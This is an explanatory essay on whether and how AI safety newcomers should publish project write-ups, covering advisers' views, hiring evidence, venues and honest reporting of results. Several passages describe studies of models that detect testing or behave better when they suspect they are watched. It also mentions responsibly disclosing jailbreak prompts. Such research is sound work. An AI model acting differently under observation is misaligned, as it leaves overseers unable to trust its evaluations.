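# Publishing AI Safety Project Write-Ups for Feedback and a Track Record

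## What the advice says and who gives it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People often enter it from a software job or a degree in another subject, by taking a short course that ends with a small project. They might rerun a published experiment on a different model, or repair research code that nobody else could get to work. Afterward, they can leave the project in a folder, send it to a few people, or publish a write-up. A write-up is any written account of a finished or abandoned project, from a short blog post to a full paper.

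Several career advisers in AI safety tell newcomers to publish their project write-ups. They say publishing brings feedback from more experienced people, visibility to employers, and a track record, meaning public work that strangers can use to judge someone's ability. These advisers include the training organisation BlueDot Impact; Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind; Charlie Rogers-Smith, who wrote a long careers guide in 2022; and Alex Lawsen, who managed the career advisers at the non-profit 80,000 Hours. They addressed different readers in different years, and their specific recommendations differ.

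### The places to publish

LessWrong, which comes up repeatedly in this advice, is a public forum where much AI safety work appears and where readers vote on posts. The votes add up to a score called karma, which both posts and users have. The LessWrong copy of Rogers-Smith's guide, for instance, has collected about 69 points since June 2022.

The Alignment Forum is a narrower site linked to LessWrong. It publishes technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and restricts who may post. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum and opened under its present name on 29 October 2018. Its founders wanted it to give leading researchers a place to discuss new ideas and to help onboard new researchers. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work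 out how to do the most good, and some newcomers to AI safety post there too.

Papers usually go to arXiv, a public server for research that may not have passed peer review. Short announcements go to X, formerly Twitter, mostly as threads of linked posts.

### BlueDot's courses

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on the risks of advanced AI. It has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million, according to *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, the page advertising its current project course. In a BlueDot project sprint, participants do and present one small project over a few weeks. The sprint was the last part of a longer alignment course in 2024 and is now a separate course.

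The 2024 version of the course had fairly modest requirements. BlueDot Impact gave participants four weeks and told them to spend at least four hours a week on the project and finish with "some public product", which could be the project itself, a blog post, a YouTube video or something else. It recommended that participants attach their names but accepted anonymous and pseudonymous work. Participants also submitted their projects to BlueDot, which scored them and awarded prizes, so every project had at least one reader. A unit called *Building in public* included an optional reading titled *Your posts should be on arXiv*, but BlueDot did not require participants to post there.

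The current sprint has a more clearly defined output. Participants put in 25 hours and, according to the course page, publish a blog post and an X thread. Applicants who cannot code may do a written project instead, such as a reflection on an earlier BlueDot course. In the outline of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, the fourth of five units covers writing up and sharing the work, and the fifth is a project demo. Some participants then present at BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, a Zoom event with two- to three-minute talks followed by small-group discussions.

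Much of the feedback in this arrangement comes from people BlueDot brings together. Each week, participants spend an hour with an AI safety expert and about eight peers. Someone who does a project alone and posts it doesn't get these sessions, so BlueDot's experience with its own graduates may be weaker evidence for posting in general.

The projects are modest in scope and fairly technical. In March 2026 BlueDot Impact published excerpts from the best submissions to its five-week January sprint. Ivan Wiryadi tested whether probes built to spot high-stakes conversations still worked after he translated the test conversations into Indonesian. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They worked almost as well in Indonesian, with the average score on one Llama model falling from 0.905 to 0.896. Kaushik Srivatsan asked whether the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 can detect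 when someone is testing it. Another write-up on the same blog reported a largely negative result. Its author inserted reasoning about being monitored into a Llama model's scratchpad, expecting this to change how often the model complied with harmful requests, and found practically no change. Wiryadi's full version is on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Srivatsan's is on a personal Substack newsletter.

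BlueDot Impact gives its most specific publishing instructions in a guide for software engineers who have finished its technical course, which was online by March 2026. Li-Lian Ang, who describes herself as BlueDot's first hire, appears to have written the guide, since readers are asked to email suggestions to her. BlueDot asks engineers to block out 20 to 40 hours, finish something within a week, and spend at least one full day of that time on the write-up. For research projects, it tells them to concentrate on an X thread and on posts to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It also suggests GitHub, LinkedIn and a personal blog. The guide doesn't mention the Alignment Forum's posting restrictions, so a newcomer who follows it literally may get stuck at that step.

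BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* answers "probably yes if you can code", but tells people who already have a strong portfolio to apply for jobs first.

### Nanda, Rogers-Smith and Lawsen

Nanda leads work at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. By September 2025 he was urging newcomers to aim for public output wherever they could. He said anyone who finds publishing intimidating can start with a private document for friends or collaborators, and he did not expect polished write-ups of the throwaway exercises he thinks beginners should start with. His case for publishing is the broadest of the four advisers' and covers papers as well as blog posts.

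Rogers-Smith's advice is older and more conditional. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), he recommended posting for two purposes, one of which was getting a grant. He thought people applied for grants too rarely, and he told them to apply at once, even without a reference or any proof of competence. Those who wanted better odds could "do an alignment project first and post it to LessWrong", perhaps as part of a course, but this was optional and he did not want anyone to delay an application for it.

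The other purpose he gave was finding a mentor. Readers who hoped to apprentice under a conceptual researcher, someone who reasons about hypothetical AI systems more than they experiment on existing ones, might post on the Alignment Forum to look for a mentor. He began the guide's discussion of conceptual research by admitting that he didn't really know how to pursue it, and he warned that mentors in that area were scarce.

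Elsewhere in the guide he gave a more general rule, which has aged better than the programmes and deadlines listed around it. He told readers to look for hard-to-fake signals, meaning evidence of ability that someone without it would struggle to produce, and he ranked a few. Replicating a machine learning paper is good, releasing the code as well is better, and adding a blog post about what you learned is better still. A blog post about failed research is better than failed research that nobody hears of. He was ranking how the work looks to an outsider, and he first reminded readers that becoming competent matters more than showing it.

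Lawsen's remarks are the easiest to overinterpret. They come from 80,000 Hours' *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (September 2023), a podcast interview for people planning careers of many kinds. One of the ten mistakes is "not trying hard enough to fail", which means testing a career so cautiously that no outcome could give you reason to stop. His example is someone who might want to become a journalist, a public intellectual or a blogger, but who writes drafts without sharing them or posts on the EA Forum once every six months under another name. He says this person will likely get little feedback and improve little, and after two years may still have no idea how good their writing is.

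The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had a similar story from her time at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She kept early drafts from colleagues and put off publishing because she did not want to hear that the work was weak. Lawsen replied that a capable person who works this way will reliably produce something at least passable, and so will never hear that another job might suit them better.

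Neither of them was talking about AI safety course projects. Lawsen wanted a test that could come out badly, and publishing is one way to get that. He also praised an exercise that involved no publishing, in which someone interested in biosecurity spends ten hours over a weekend summarising part of the field, then sends the summary to a few people to see "whether they think it's nonsense". A newcomer who shows a project to several candid experts would meet his standard without posting anything.

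BlueDot and Lawsen disagree slightly about pseudonyms. In 2024 BlueDot preferred real names but allowed pseudonyms, whereas Lawsen treats leaving off your name as part of the pattern of avoidance. He doesn't explain what a writer loses by using a pseudonym. Readers can criticise a pseudonymous post as freely as a signed one, so the loss is presumably to the writer's track record, which has to be tied to a name.

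### How the advisers are connected

These advisers did not reach their views independently. Rogers-Smith's guide is the best record of the connections, because it acknowledges his sources and helpers at the top. Nanda helped him start the project, and Rogers-Smith says he "straight-up copied stuff" from seven people, including Nanda. He also thanks Nanda, Jamie Bernardi and an "Alex Lawson" (almost certainly Lawsen, misspelt) for feedback. BlueDot Impact's blog index credits Bernardi and Adam Jones with a later post, from July 2024, on writing as a way to learn.

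BlueDot later reissued the guide. The podcast edition credits Rogers-Smith "with minor updates by Adam Jones", who had also written a post in June 2024 on why BlueDot works in public. At least one change favours BlueDot, as the reissue directs readers new to the arguments for alignment to the AI Alignment Course, which BlueDot ran, instead of the handful of essays recommended in the 2022 text.

Nanda is also close to BlueDot. The sprint page includes his endorsement of a BlueDot course, under a heading for alumni. The guide for software engineers cites him only for the advice to start writing early, and the case for publishing at all is BlueDot's own.

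80,000 Hours is part of the same circle. Rogers-Smith repeatedly refers readers to its advising service, and a commenter on his guide noted that 80,000 Hours had based its own review of technical safety careers on the guide. BlueDot Impact has also acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Lawsen later joined. That link is weak because he recorded the interview before he moved, and people in such a small field often change jobs between a handful of organisations.

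The advice may still be right, but the advisers' agreement is weaker evidence for it if they are repeating one another. Suppose a competent adviser is twice as likely to recommend publishing if it helps newcomers as if it doesn't. A newcomer who starts at even odds and hears the recommendation from four advisers, each with separate evidence, should double the odds four times, to 16 to 1, or about a 94 per cent chance that publishing helps. If three of the four are repeating the first, the newcomer should double the odds only once, to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. The factor of two is invented, but with any factor above one, four separate recommendations justify more confidence than one repeated three times.

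The real case falls somewhere between these extremes, because the advisers' experience overlaps less than their texts do. Nanda has supervised many beginners. BlueDot Impact has watched its own participants and reports that it has asked hiring managers in government, non-profits and AI companies what they look for. Lawsen drew on conversations with people seeking career advice, but he was answering a related but different question. Rogers-Smith says he was largely compiling what others, including Nanda, had told him. That leaves, roughly, closer to two independent judgements than four. BlueDot, which made one of them, has a stake in the answer because it features the best projects on its website and social media accounts, where they also advertise its course.

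## Deciding whether to publish, and when

The advisers promise newcomers that publishing a write-up will bring clearer thinking, feedback, chance contacts and evidence for employers. Someone who keeps a write-up private would still get some of these benefits, so the decision depends on how much publishing adds.

### Clearer thinking and feedback

Writing up a project helps because the author has to state the claim, the evidence for it and why anyone should care, and will notice if one of these is missing. BlueDot Impact compares it to explaining your codebase to a new hire. If you struggle, you probably understood the code less well than you thought. Nanda, who has supervised about 50 junior researchers, says people often first understand what a project was about when they write it up, and then notice that they forgot an experiment. Neither source offers evidence beyond experience, but the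 claim is plausible and anyone can test it on their own project in an afternoon.

Authors get most of this benefit before they post anything. Expecting strangers to check their numbers gives them a reason to check first, but writing a private draft for one demanding colleague would give them much the same reason. The benefit also depends on authors doing the writing themselves. Nanda recommends using language models for criticism and to get past writer's block, but tells people not to have them do all the writing.

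The case for publishing to get feedback is weaker. Readers can point out a bug, an obvious comparison the author left out, or an earlier paper with the same result. But BlueDot Impact, which tells engineers that the write-up is how they get feedback, also reassures nervous ones that their work is "far more likely to get drowned out in the noise than criticised". If that is right, many people who post for feedback won't get much.

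Comments on a finished post also come late, when the author has already done the work and may not want to rerun anything. Nanda thinks the best time to ask a mentor or collaborator for feedback is often when the write-up is still a bullet-point outline, and BlueDot also tells people to explain the project to others while they work on it. A newcomer who does this will get the most useful criticism before posting. A public post can still attract comments from people the author didn't know to ask, such as a researcher who tried the same thing last year.

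Writers can now also get criticism from language models. The models tend to flatter the user, so Nanda suggested in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that people pretend someone else wrote the draft and ask for a brutal assessment. This can catch unclear passages and some errors, which further reduces what a newcomer gains by posting.

### Chance contacts

Nanda uses "luck surface area" to mean the number of openings a person leaves for something good to happen. Increasing it is the promised benefit that depends most on publishing, because a private document can't reach a future collaborator whom its author has never heard of.

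Nanda's own story is the best-known example. He once set himself to write a blog post every day for a month, and told 80,000 Hours that this was how he met his partner of four years and produced some of the public work that helped build mechanistic interpretability. His unedited three-hour YouTube video of himself reading a research paper drew about 30,000 views. Wiblin, who interviewed him, puts writing publicly at the top of a list of ways to get lucky in his summary of the interview, but Nanda brought up the month of posts mainly as a cure for perfectionism.

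BlueDot Impact adds that many of its graduates found co-founders, collaborators, jobs or funding by posting projects. It doesn't say how many posted and heard nothing, and those graduates have little reason to report back. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists career profiles with titles such as "Quitting FinTech for AI Safety" but no comparable profile of a graduate whose project led nowhere. Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck, including the luck of joining a tiny field just before it grew. The field is much more crowded for a newcomer posting in late 2026.

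If nobody reads a post, its author loses little beyond the time spent preparing it. If one post in fifty leads to a job or a good mentor, a day spent on each could be worthwhile, but nobody knows whether the true rate is close to that.

### Evidence for employers

Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain bet. The manager knows little about each applicant, and every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit, so the manager discounts claims that any of them could make. The manager learns almost nothing from a cover letter that professes a passion for safety, because weak applicants can write one too. Hard-to-fake signals are valuable because strong applicants can produce them much more easily than weak ones. Nanda therefore advises applicants to do good research and share it. He thinks a good enough record can reduce the interview to checking for red flags and testing whether the applicant can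 really write code and run experiments.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 10 of them would be good at it. Six of those 10 have an impressive write-up, and so do 9 of the other 90. If a manager considers only these 15 applicants, the share of good ones rises from 10 per cent to 40 per cent. It rises only because good applicants are more likely to have an impressive write-up. If both groups were equally likely to have one, the share would stay at 10 per cent.

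Rogers-Smith applied the same idea to PhD applications. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, he ranked evidence of research ability from weakest to strongest, starting with having done some research, then a paper on arXiv, then a published paper, and finally a published paper with a reference letter from someone who has seen many students and has a good record of predicting which ones succeed. The top two levels add the judgement of reviewers and then of a referee who can compare the applicant with others. Blog posts appear in his rankings of replications and failed research, but not in this one. He thought a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning programme took, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Someone set on a PhD should probably spend the spare month on a paper.

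The most direct claims that projects help people get jobs come from BlueDot Impact. Its guide for software engineers says the writer has spoken to several hiring managers who made offers to candidates, or fast-tracked them, because of excellent projects. Elsewhere, BlueDot calls an excellent project "one of the strongest hiring signals", based on what hiring managers told it. These are anecdotes from an organisation that runs a project course. BlueDot doesn't name the managers or say how many candidates with excellent projects they turned down.

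The hiring managers praised excellent projects, and a project can be excellent without being published. An applicant can attach a private write-up and a link to the code, and the manager can judge both even if the work was never posted on LessWrong. Publishing helps more when the employer finds the candidate, or when readers have already looked for flaws in the work.

Surveys of employers give somewhat better evidence. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports what he and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people running organisations in the field. Respondents "strongly emphasised" being public with one's work, because employers need to know that a candidate can do the job and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. Barnes doesn't say how many respondents said this, and what they say they like may differ from what decides their hiring. In 80,000 Hours'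 *Survey results*, the same respondents ranked BlueDot's courses first among ways to build skills. Several said a course could give a talented person enough AI background to be hired, except in technical research, which is the work many project write-ups are meant to lead to.

BlueDot Impact's 2026 post *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers want people with a strong track record, from years of experience "or a few impressive projects". In the profiles that follow, the engineer has shipped good code at a demanding company, and the research lead is a recognised expert with publications. A single 25-hour project would look weak compared with either record. The post ends by recommending a BlueDot course.

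MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that they rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who has, which is discouraging for newcomers. Senior people who can supervise are scarce, so a bad hire is especially harmful, and organisations learn much more from direct experience of a candidate than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Some organisations found that even three months on a fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision, so a 25-hour project is unlikely to be enough.

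MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. It also has an interest in reporting that references count, because its mentors supply the kind its interviewees want. BlueDot, which runs project courses, has a similar interest in reporting that projects count. Both may be right, since a write-up can help someone get the mentor who later writes the reference. Nanda gives this as a reason to have public work before approaching anyone. For many newcomers, a write-up seems more likely to lead to a job this way than through an offer from a stranger who liked it.

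Nobody appears to have published outcome data on any of this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people know about hiring in the field, found many open questions about every type of role. A useful study would follow newcomers with projects of similar quality, some published and some not, and count their interviews and jobs a year later. Without such a study, newcomers have to rely on employers' stated preferences and success stories. These make it likely that good work helps, but they don't show how much publishing it adds.

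### How soon to publish

Nanda and BlueDot disagree about when to start publishing. Nanda's plan for learning mechanistic interpretability begins with at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small language model from scratch. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, taking at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. Nanda tells learners not to worry about public output during these weeks, though they can write up a good result. He wants them to think seriously about write-ups only afterwards, when they work in sprints of one to two weeks and drop each project unless it looks truly promising.

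He reasons that people learn fastest where feedback comes fastest. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether the code works. It can take months to find out whether a project was worth doing, so he leaves until later the skill of choosing projects, which researchers call research taste.

BlueDot's path to publication is much faster. Its 25-hour sprint is about as long as one of Nanda's throwaway projects, but it ends in a published post. Including the 30-hour technical course that usually comes first, a participant could publish after about 55 hours. Nanda counts a working month as about 200 hours, so someone who used all the time he allows would reach the write-up stage after 300 to 400 hours.

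They also disagree about what a short project is for. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (2026) says research taste is the skill to build in a sprint, but Nanda tells beginners to ignore it at first. BlueDot's own guide for engineers says taste takes months to develop. Nanda's position seems more convincing, because one project gives a newcomer very few research decisions to learn from.

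When to publish depends largely on how much time the newcomer has. Someone with a free month could do eight practice projects of two and a half days each. If they gave each one the full day of writing that BlueDot recommends, they would spend eight of their 20 working days on write-ups, mostly of work they had meant to throw away. They would do better to publish only the best one. Someone with a full-time job and 25 spare hours has time for only one project, and will have nothing to show for it unless they write it up.

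People who already have a good portfolio have less reason to wait before applying for jobs. BlueDot Impact reports that hiring managers think candidates often underestimate their experience, and says employers don't penalise people who reapply and point out what has changed. An application sent now may succeed, and if it fails, the applicant can reapply and point to a later project.

### When AI does much of the work

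Rogers-Smith wrote his rankings in 2022, when replicating a machine learning paper took a lot of skill and time. His guide quotes DeepMind as saying it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours, if their interests matched. Vibe-coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. In the 2026 post on vibe-coding, BlueDot Impact says AI coding tools can set up a whole machine learning experiment in minutes, and tells sprint participants to use them for all their code. A working replication therefore no longer shows that its author could have written the code unaided.

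In the earlier example, AI might raise the number of good applicants with an impressive write-up from six to eight out of 10, and the number of weaker ones from nine to 36 out of 90. The manager would then have 44 impressive write-ups to read, and only 18 per cent would come from good applicants, compared with 40 per cent before. Even if all the write-ups were better than before, each would be weaker evidence of the applicant's ability.

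BlueDot answers that handwritten code won't impress anyone, and that readers look for clear thinking and depth. This is fair about code, but language models can also suggest the question, interpret the results and draft the text. The problem is already acute in mathematics. Lemire (2026) argues in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis within weeks.

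In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) wants mathematics hiring committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves, and to give those activities weight when they hire.

AI safety employers could also count only a few of each candidate's recent projects and test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would then gain nothing by posting ten quick projects. Interviewers can check whether a candidate made the decisions in a project by asking why they chose that model, what would have changed their mind, and what they tried that failed. An applicant who let an AI system make those choices will struggle to answer. The limit on recent projects would be harder on newcomers than on established researchers, who also have older work to show.

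The ability to check AI output may itself become a signal. MATS Research's interviewees said senior engineers spot badly designed AI code and correct it, while junior ones often accept it and build something that somebody later has to rewrite. BlueDot advises participants to have the model summarise its own code and to keep asking questions until they are confident. This check is weak because a model that misunderstood the experiment may repeat the mistake in its summary. Nanda suggested to 80,000 Hours giving one model's answer to another, preferably from a different company, and asking it to find the flaws. Readers can learn more about an author from a write-up that reports an error the author caught this way, with the results before and after the correction, than from a clean chart.

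A write-up is easier to fake than it was in 2022, so a hiring manager should probably treat it only as a reason to talk to its author. It can still lead to that conversation.

### Reasons to hold back

A bad post can hurt a newcomer's reputation. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that experienced researchers are good at recognising hype and think less of the people who wrote it, and these researchers are often the ones who might later hire them. He wants important limitations in the abstract because many readers stop there. A newcomer can publish a shaky result if they describe it as shaky, but if they don't have time to describe it honestly, it's better to wait.

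Some findings could also help people misuse AI systems. If an author finds a prompt that reliably gets dangerous instructions out of a public model, they can tell the developer first and later describe the weakness without printing the prompt. Other work could speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Anthropic's research on induction heads, a mechanism that helps language models continue patterns from earlier in a text, was a core motivation for two later papers on making models more capable. Authors can't reliably take something back once it is online, so they should show doubtful cases privately to a senior researcher first.

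Nanda thinks newcomers worry far too much that their safety work will also advance general capabilities. He told 80,000 Hours that useful safety work will usually make models better in some way, because a model that does what people want is a better product. He asks whether the work helps safety more than it helps general capabilities. Most first projects, such as rerunning a known test on another model, easily meet that standard. This reassurance rests partly on the assumption that beginners are unlikely to find anything powerful. If Lemire is right about what non-experts can now do with AI, that assumption is less safe than it was a few years ago.

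Confidentiality is the more common obstacle. A software engineer may have used an employer's code, data or computing account, or signed a contract that gives the employer rights over side projects. A collaborator may have shared unpublished results, or want to submit the work to a venue that restricts earlier publication. The author should ask for permission before posting, and preferably before starting. If the answer is no, the project may still be useful as practice, and a collaborator who saw the work can vouch for its author.

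### One newcomer's decision

Marta, an invented newcomer, has been a software engineer at a payments company for six years and wants to work on AI safety. Over five weeks, she spent 25 hours using an AI coding tool to rerun, on a newer model, a published test of whether a model behaves better when it suspects it is being watched. The effect was about half as large as in the published test.

She should first ask whether anything has to stay private. The test is already public and her result would not help anyone planning misuse, but she borrowed a small data-processing script from work, so she replaces it. She also checks that her contract lets her publish side projects.

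Next she should ask whether she needs the write-up before she applies for jobs. She has years of professional experience, so she applies for two engineering roles that week and mentions the project in one sentence of each application. If she were applying for a PhD, she would look for a supervisor and try to turn the work into a paper.

Then she should check whether she can defend the result without AI help. She explains it to a friend and gets stuck on why the code discards some of the model's answers, a step the coding tool had added. When she reruns the experiment without that step, the effect disappears, which changes her conclusion and gives her something more interesting to report.

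Finally, she should decide whether the write-up is worth a day of her time. If this were the third of eight practice projects, a page of private notes would do. But it's her only project, and people who use the original test would want to know that the result can depend on which answers they discard. She sends an outline to two people who know the subject, gives them a week to object, and spends a Saturday writing the post.

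## Writing the post and choosing where to put it

Marta's Saturday roughly matches the full day of writing that BlueDot Impact recommends. An eight-hour day is 20 per cent of a 40-hour project and 40 per cent of a 20-hour one. In a 25-hour sprint, it is 32 per cent and leaves 17 hours for reading, coding and experiments. BlueDot says the biggest mistake people make is treating the write-up as an afterthought.

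Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* describes how to spend the time. The advice draws mostly on interpretability papers, but he says elsewhere that it also fits high-effort blog posts. A first post can skip some of it, such as a separate related-work section.

### From results to a published post

The first step is to choose one to three claims. To find them, Nanda suggests listing everything you learned, showing the list to someone, and asking yourself which items you could comfortably defend. Readers rarely take away more than a few sentences, so an author who reports nine findings can't control which ones they remember.

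The next step is to check the evidence for those claims. Nanda tries to re-implement key experiments from scratch or reach the same result with a different method. For a small project, an easier version is to describe the experiment to a fresh AI coding session, without showing it the old code, and see whether the results match. If you haven't checked whether somebody has already done the same project, this is the time to check. Nanda recommends language models for a quick literature search.

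The next step is to write the summary. One sentence puts the topic in context and another explains what was unknown. The summary then gives the main result with a number, the most serious limitation, and what a reader should now think or do differently. BlueDot's advice is similar but shorter, which is to lead with what you did and then explain why it matters.

The next step is to outline the experiments, results and planned figures in bullet points and cut any bullet the post doesn't need. It helps to send the outline to a few people before writing any prose. Nanda suggests swapping work with someone who is also writing a paper, which should suit sprint participants because they all reach the same stage in the same week. It also helps to ask readers to repeat the main claim in their own words, since people often say something is clear when it isn't.

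It helps to make the figures before the full draft, deciding what the reader should notice in each one and writing a caption that makes sense without the main text. Charts should be readable without telling red from green, which about 4 per cent of people can't do. If the post recommends a method, the chart should also show how well a simple standard method does. Nanda complains that interpretability researchers often show that a new technique gets decent results without checking whether it beats the obvious alternative.

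The main difficulty in drafting is that you have spent weeks on the project and the reader hasn't. Readers need the exact model version, the prompts, the number of answers and why you left any out. If you quote the model's answers, you should either pick them at random or say that you chose the most striking ones.

The code is worth publishing with the post. Nanda advises checking that it runs on a fresh machine, adding short instructions, and including a notebook that runs the key parts. It's safest to check for passwords and access keys before publishing, because deleting a file from a public GitHub repository doesn't remove it from the project's history.

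The last step is to announce the post. A thread on X can open with the main result and the best figure. Emailing the people whose work you built on is also worthwhile, because they are more likely than most strangers to give useful feedback.

BlueDot's rule is to divide writing time between formats in proportion to the total reading time each will get, which is the number of readers multiplied by the minutes each one spends. If 100 people read a post for six minutes each and 1,200 people read the thread for half a minute each, both get 600 minutes of reading, so each should get four of the eight hours. But a newcomer's thread might reach only 40 people, for a total of 20 minutes of reading, and should then get about 15 minutes of work. BlueDot may be right that a viral thread deserves as much effort as a detailed post, but few newcomers will write one.

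Nanda applies the same reasoning within a paper, half-jokingly recommending equal time for the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours for the rest of the text and the code, which is probably too little for a first post unless the author kept good notes.

### Reporting a weak or negative result

Nanda thinks a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result is much better than a poorly supported positive one. But Nanda also points out that a project can fail because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky, so readers can't conclude much from a failure unless they have some reason to trust the researcher. An unknown author has to use the experiment itself to give them that reason, by showing that the same code finds the effect in a case where it should appear.

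Suppose the test that Marta reran had found that an older model behaved well 12 percentage points more often when the prompt hinted that someone was watching. Her first run on a newer model showed a difference of 6 points. When she kept the answers that her code had been discarding, the difference fell to 0.5 points. She is tempted to write:

> Newer AI models no longer behave better when they think someone is watching.

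She tested only one newer model, and she doesn't know what it thought. She also hasn't shown that the effect is zero. If she collected 2,000 answers with the hint and 2,000 without, and the model behaved well about half the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/2000 + 0.25/2000), or about 3.1 points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.6 and 3.6 points. Her data rule out an effect of 12 points but not one of 2. An honest version would be:

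> In the one newer model I tested, hinting that someone was watching raised good behaviour by 0.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.6 to 3.6). The original test found a 12-point rise in an older model. An earlier version of my code showed a 6-point rise because it discarded some answers.

Before posting this, she should run her code on the older model. If she gets about 12 points, readers can believe that the code works and that the two models differ. If she gets nothing, either her code or the original result has a problem, and she should find out which before she writes about newer models.

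Weak positive results need similar care. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and many count a p-value below 0.05 as a success. Someone who tries 20 variations of an experiment should expect about one to fall below 0.05 by luck. Nanda says to be sceptical of exploratory results unless the p-value is below 0.001. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74 per cent of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Authors should therefore report how many variations they tried, including those that showed nothing.

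### Comparing the venues

The table compares the main places to publish a write-up. Effort means the time needed after the draft is finished. The estimates of effort and of how much weight employers give each place are rough judgements.

| Venue | Main readers | Entry requirements | Extra effort | Likely feedback | Weight with employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | People the author chooses | None | Almost none | Often the most useful, if the readers are candid experts | Low, unless the author attaches it to an application |
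| Personal blog | People who follow a link | None | An hour or two to set up | Usually little | Depends on the work |
| LessWrong | People interested in AI safety, from beginners to researchers | An account and moderators' approval | Under an hour | Anything from silence to detailed comments | Moderate, and higher if experts praise the post |
| Alignment Forum | Alignment researchers | Restricted posting rights | Little, for those who have access | Fewer but more expert readers | Somewhat higher than LessWrong |
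| X thread | Followers, and people who see reposts | An account | Under an hour to half a day | Short replies | Low alone, but it can lead employers to the work |
| arXiv | Machine learning researchers | An endorser and moderators' approval | A day or more | None from arXiv itself | Higher, because academics know the format |
| Workshop | Reviewers and conference attendees | Acceptance after peer review, by a deadline | Several days, plus any travel | Reviews, and conversations at the event | Probably the highest of these |

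An author can use several of these for the same project. A sensible default for a first project is a LessWrong post with the code on GitHub and a short thread that links to both. Someone who later extends the project to more models can turn it into a workshop paper. Many workshops are "non-archival", which means authors can still submit the same work to a conference.

None of the public venues reliably provides expert feedback. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new alignment journal, describes feedback on preprints and forums as "extremely uneven", with little deep expert review except for the most popular work. The founders want to attract authors away from these venues, so they have a reason to be harsh, but even well-known writers sometimes get no feedback. For example, the EA Forum copy of Nanda's paper-writing guide has 22 points and no comments.

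The founders planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. If a careful expert review costs that much, it isn't surprising when strangers don't give a newcomer one for free.

### Blog post or paper

Nanda thinks outsiders can recognise and judge an arXiv paper much more easily than a blog post, though he finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts. He says that turning a good blog post into a paper takes little extra effort, and that people overestimate how good a project has to be for arXiv or a workshop.

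David Krueger, a machine learning academic, made a stronger case in a 2023 post. He argued that alignment researchers outside universities should write up their work for academic readers and submit it to machine learning conferences, and that funders should push them to do it. The replies include a useful debate about the downsides.

One commenter, who approaches alignment through neuroscience, thought that getting into a conference would cut the useful research by half or more for some projects, partly by changing what people chose to work on. The commenter had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work, but was confident that more neuroscientists knew their ideas than would have if they had spent the same time on journal papers, because they wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them directly.

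Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that few people are so proactive. Researchers who avoid peer review can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly find a gap in their work or see that it repeats earlier work the researchers hadn't read. Early-career people with no PhD also struggle to be taken seriously without a record that outsiders recognise. Since most of the benefit of a paper goes to other people, researchers will tend to write too few. Both commenters thought that posting a paper on arXiv without sending it to a journal or conference could be a good compromise.

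Nobody in the exchange offered data. The objection about lost research time is strongest for full-time researchers with more ideas than they can pursue. A newcomer with one finished project has less to lose, though that project is also less likely to contain enough for a paper. Newcomers are probably more likely to repeat old work because they have read less, but they could reduce that risk without writing a paper by searching the literature and emailing the original researchers.

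### Getting onto arXiv

The arXiv compromise has become harder for newcomers since Nanda recommended it in September 2025. New authors could once qualify with an academic email address, but Gault (2026) reports that since January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an existing arXiv author. The endorser must have written several papers in the same area between three months and five years earlier. Each paper's arXiv page has a link showing which authors can endorse, so a newcomer can approach someone whose work they cite. arXiv asks people not to email large numbers of potential endorsers at once.

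Endorsers don't have to verify the results, but some do their own checks. Martin Monperrus, who gets many requests, and more since generative AI arrived, has a three-step procedure that begins with a verified LinkedIn profile. An expert who has already discussed the project with its author, perhaps during a sprint, is probably easier to persuade.

An endorsed paper can still fail moderation. arXiv may decline work that lacks original or substantive research, and its policy gives course projects as an example. A plain replication from a sprint could be declined for this reason, but one that uncovers a problem with the original test has a better chance of being accepted.

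People who do governance projects face another obstacle, because arXiv's computer science section now takes literature reviews and position papers only after peer review. The Decoder reported that the change doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.

Authors must also disclose significant use of AI writing tools and take responsibility for everything in the paper. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv will ban authors for a year if it finds incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote. An invented reference could count as such evidence.

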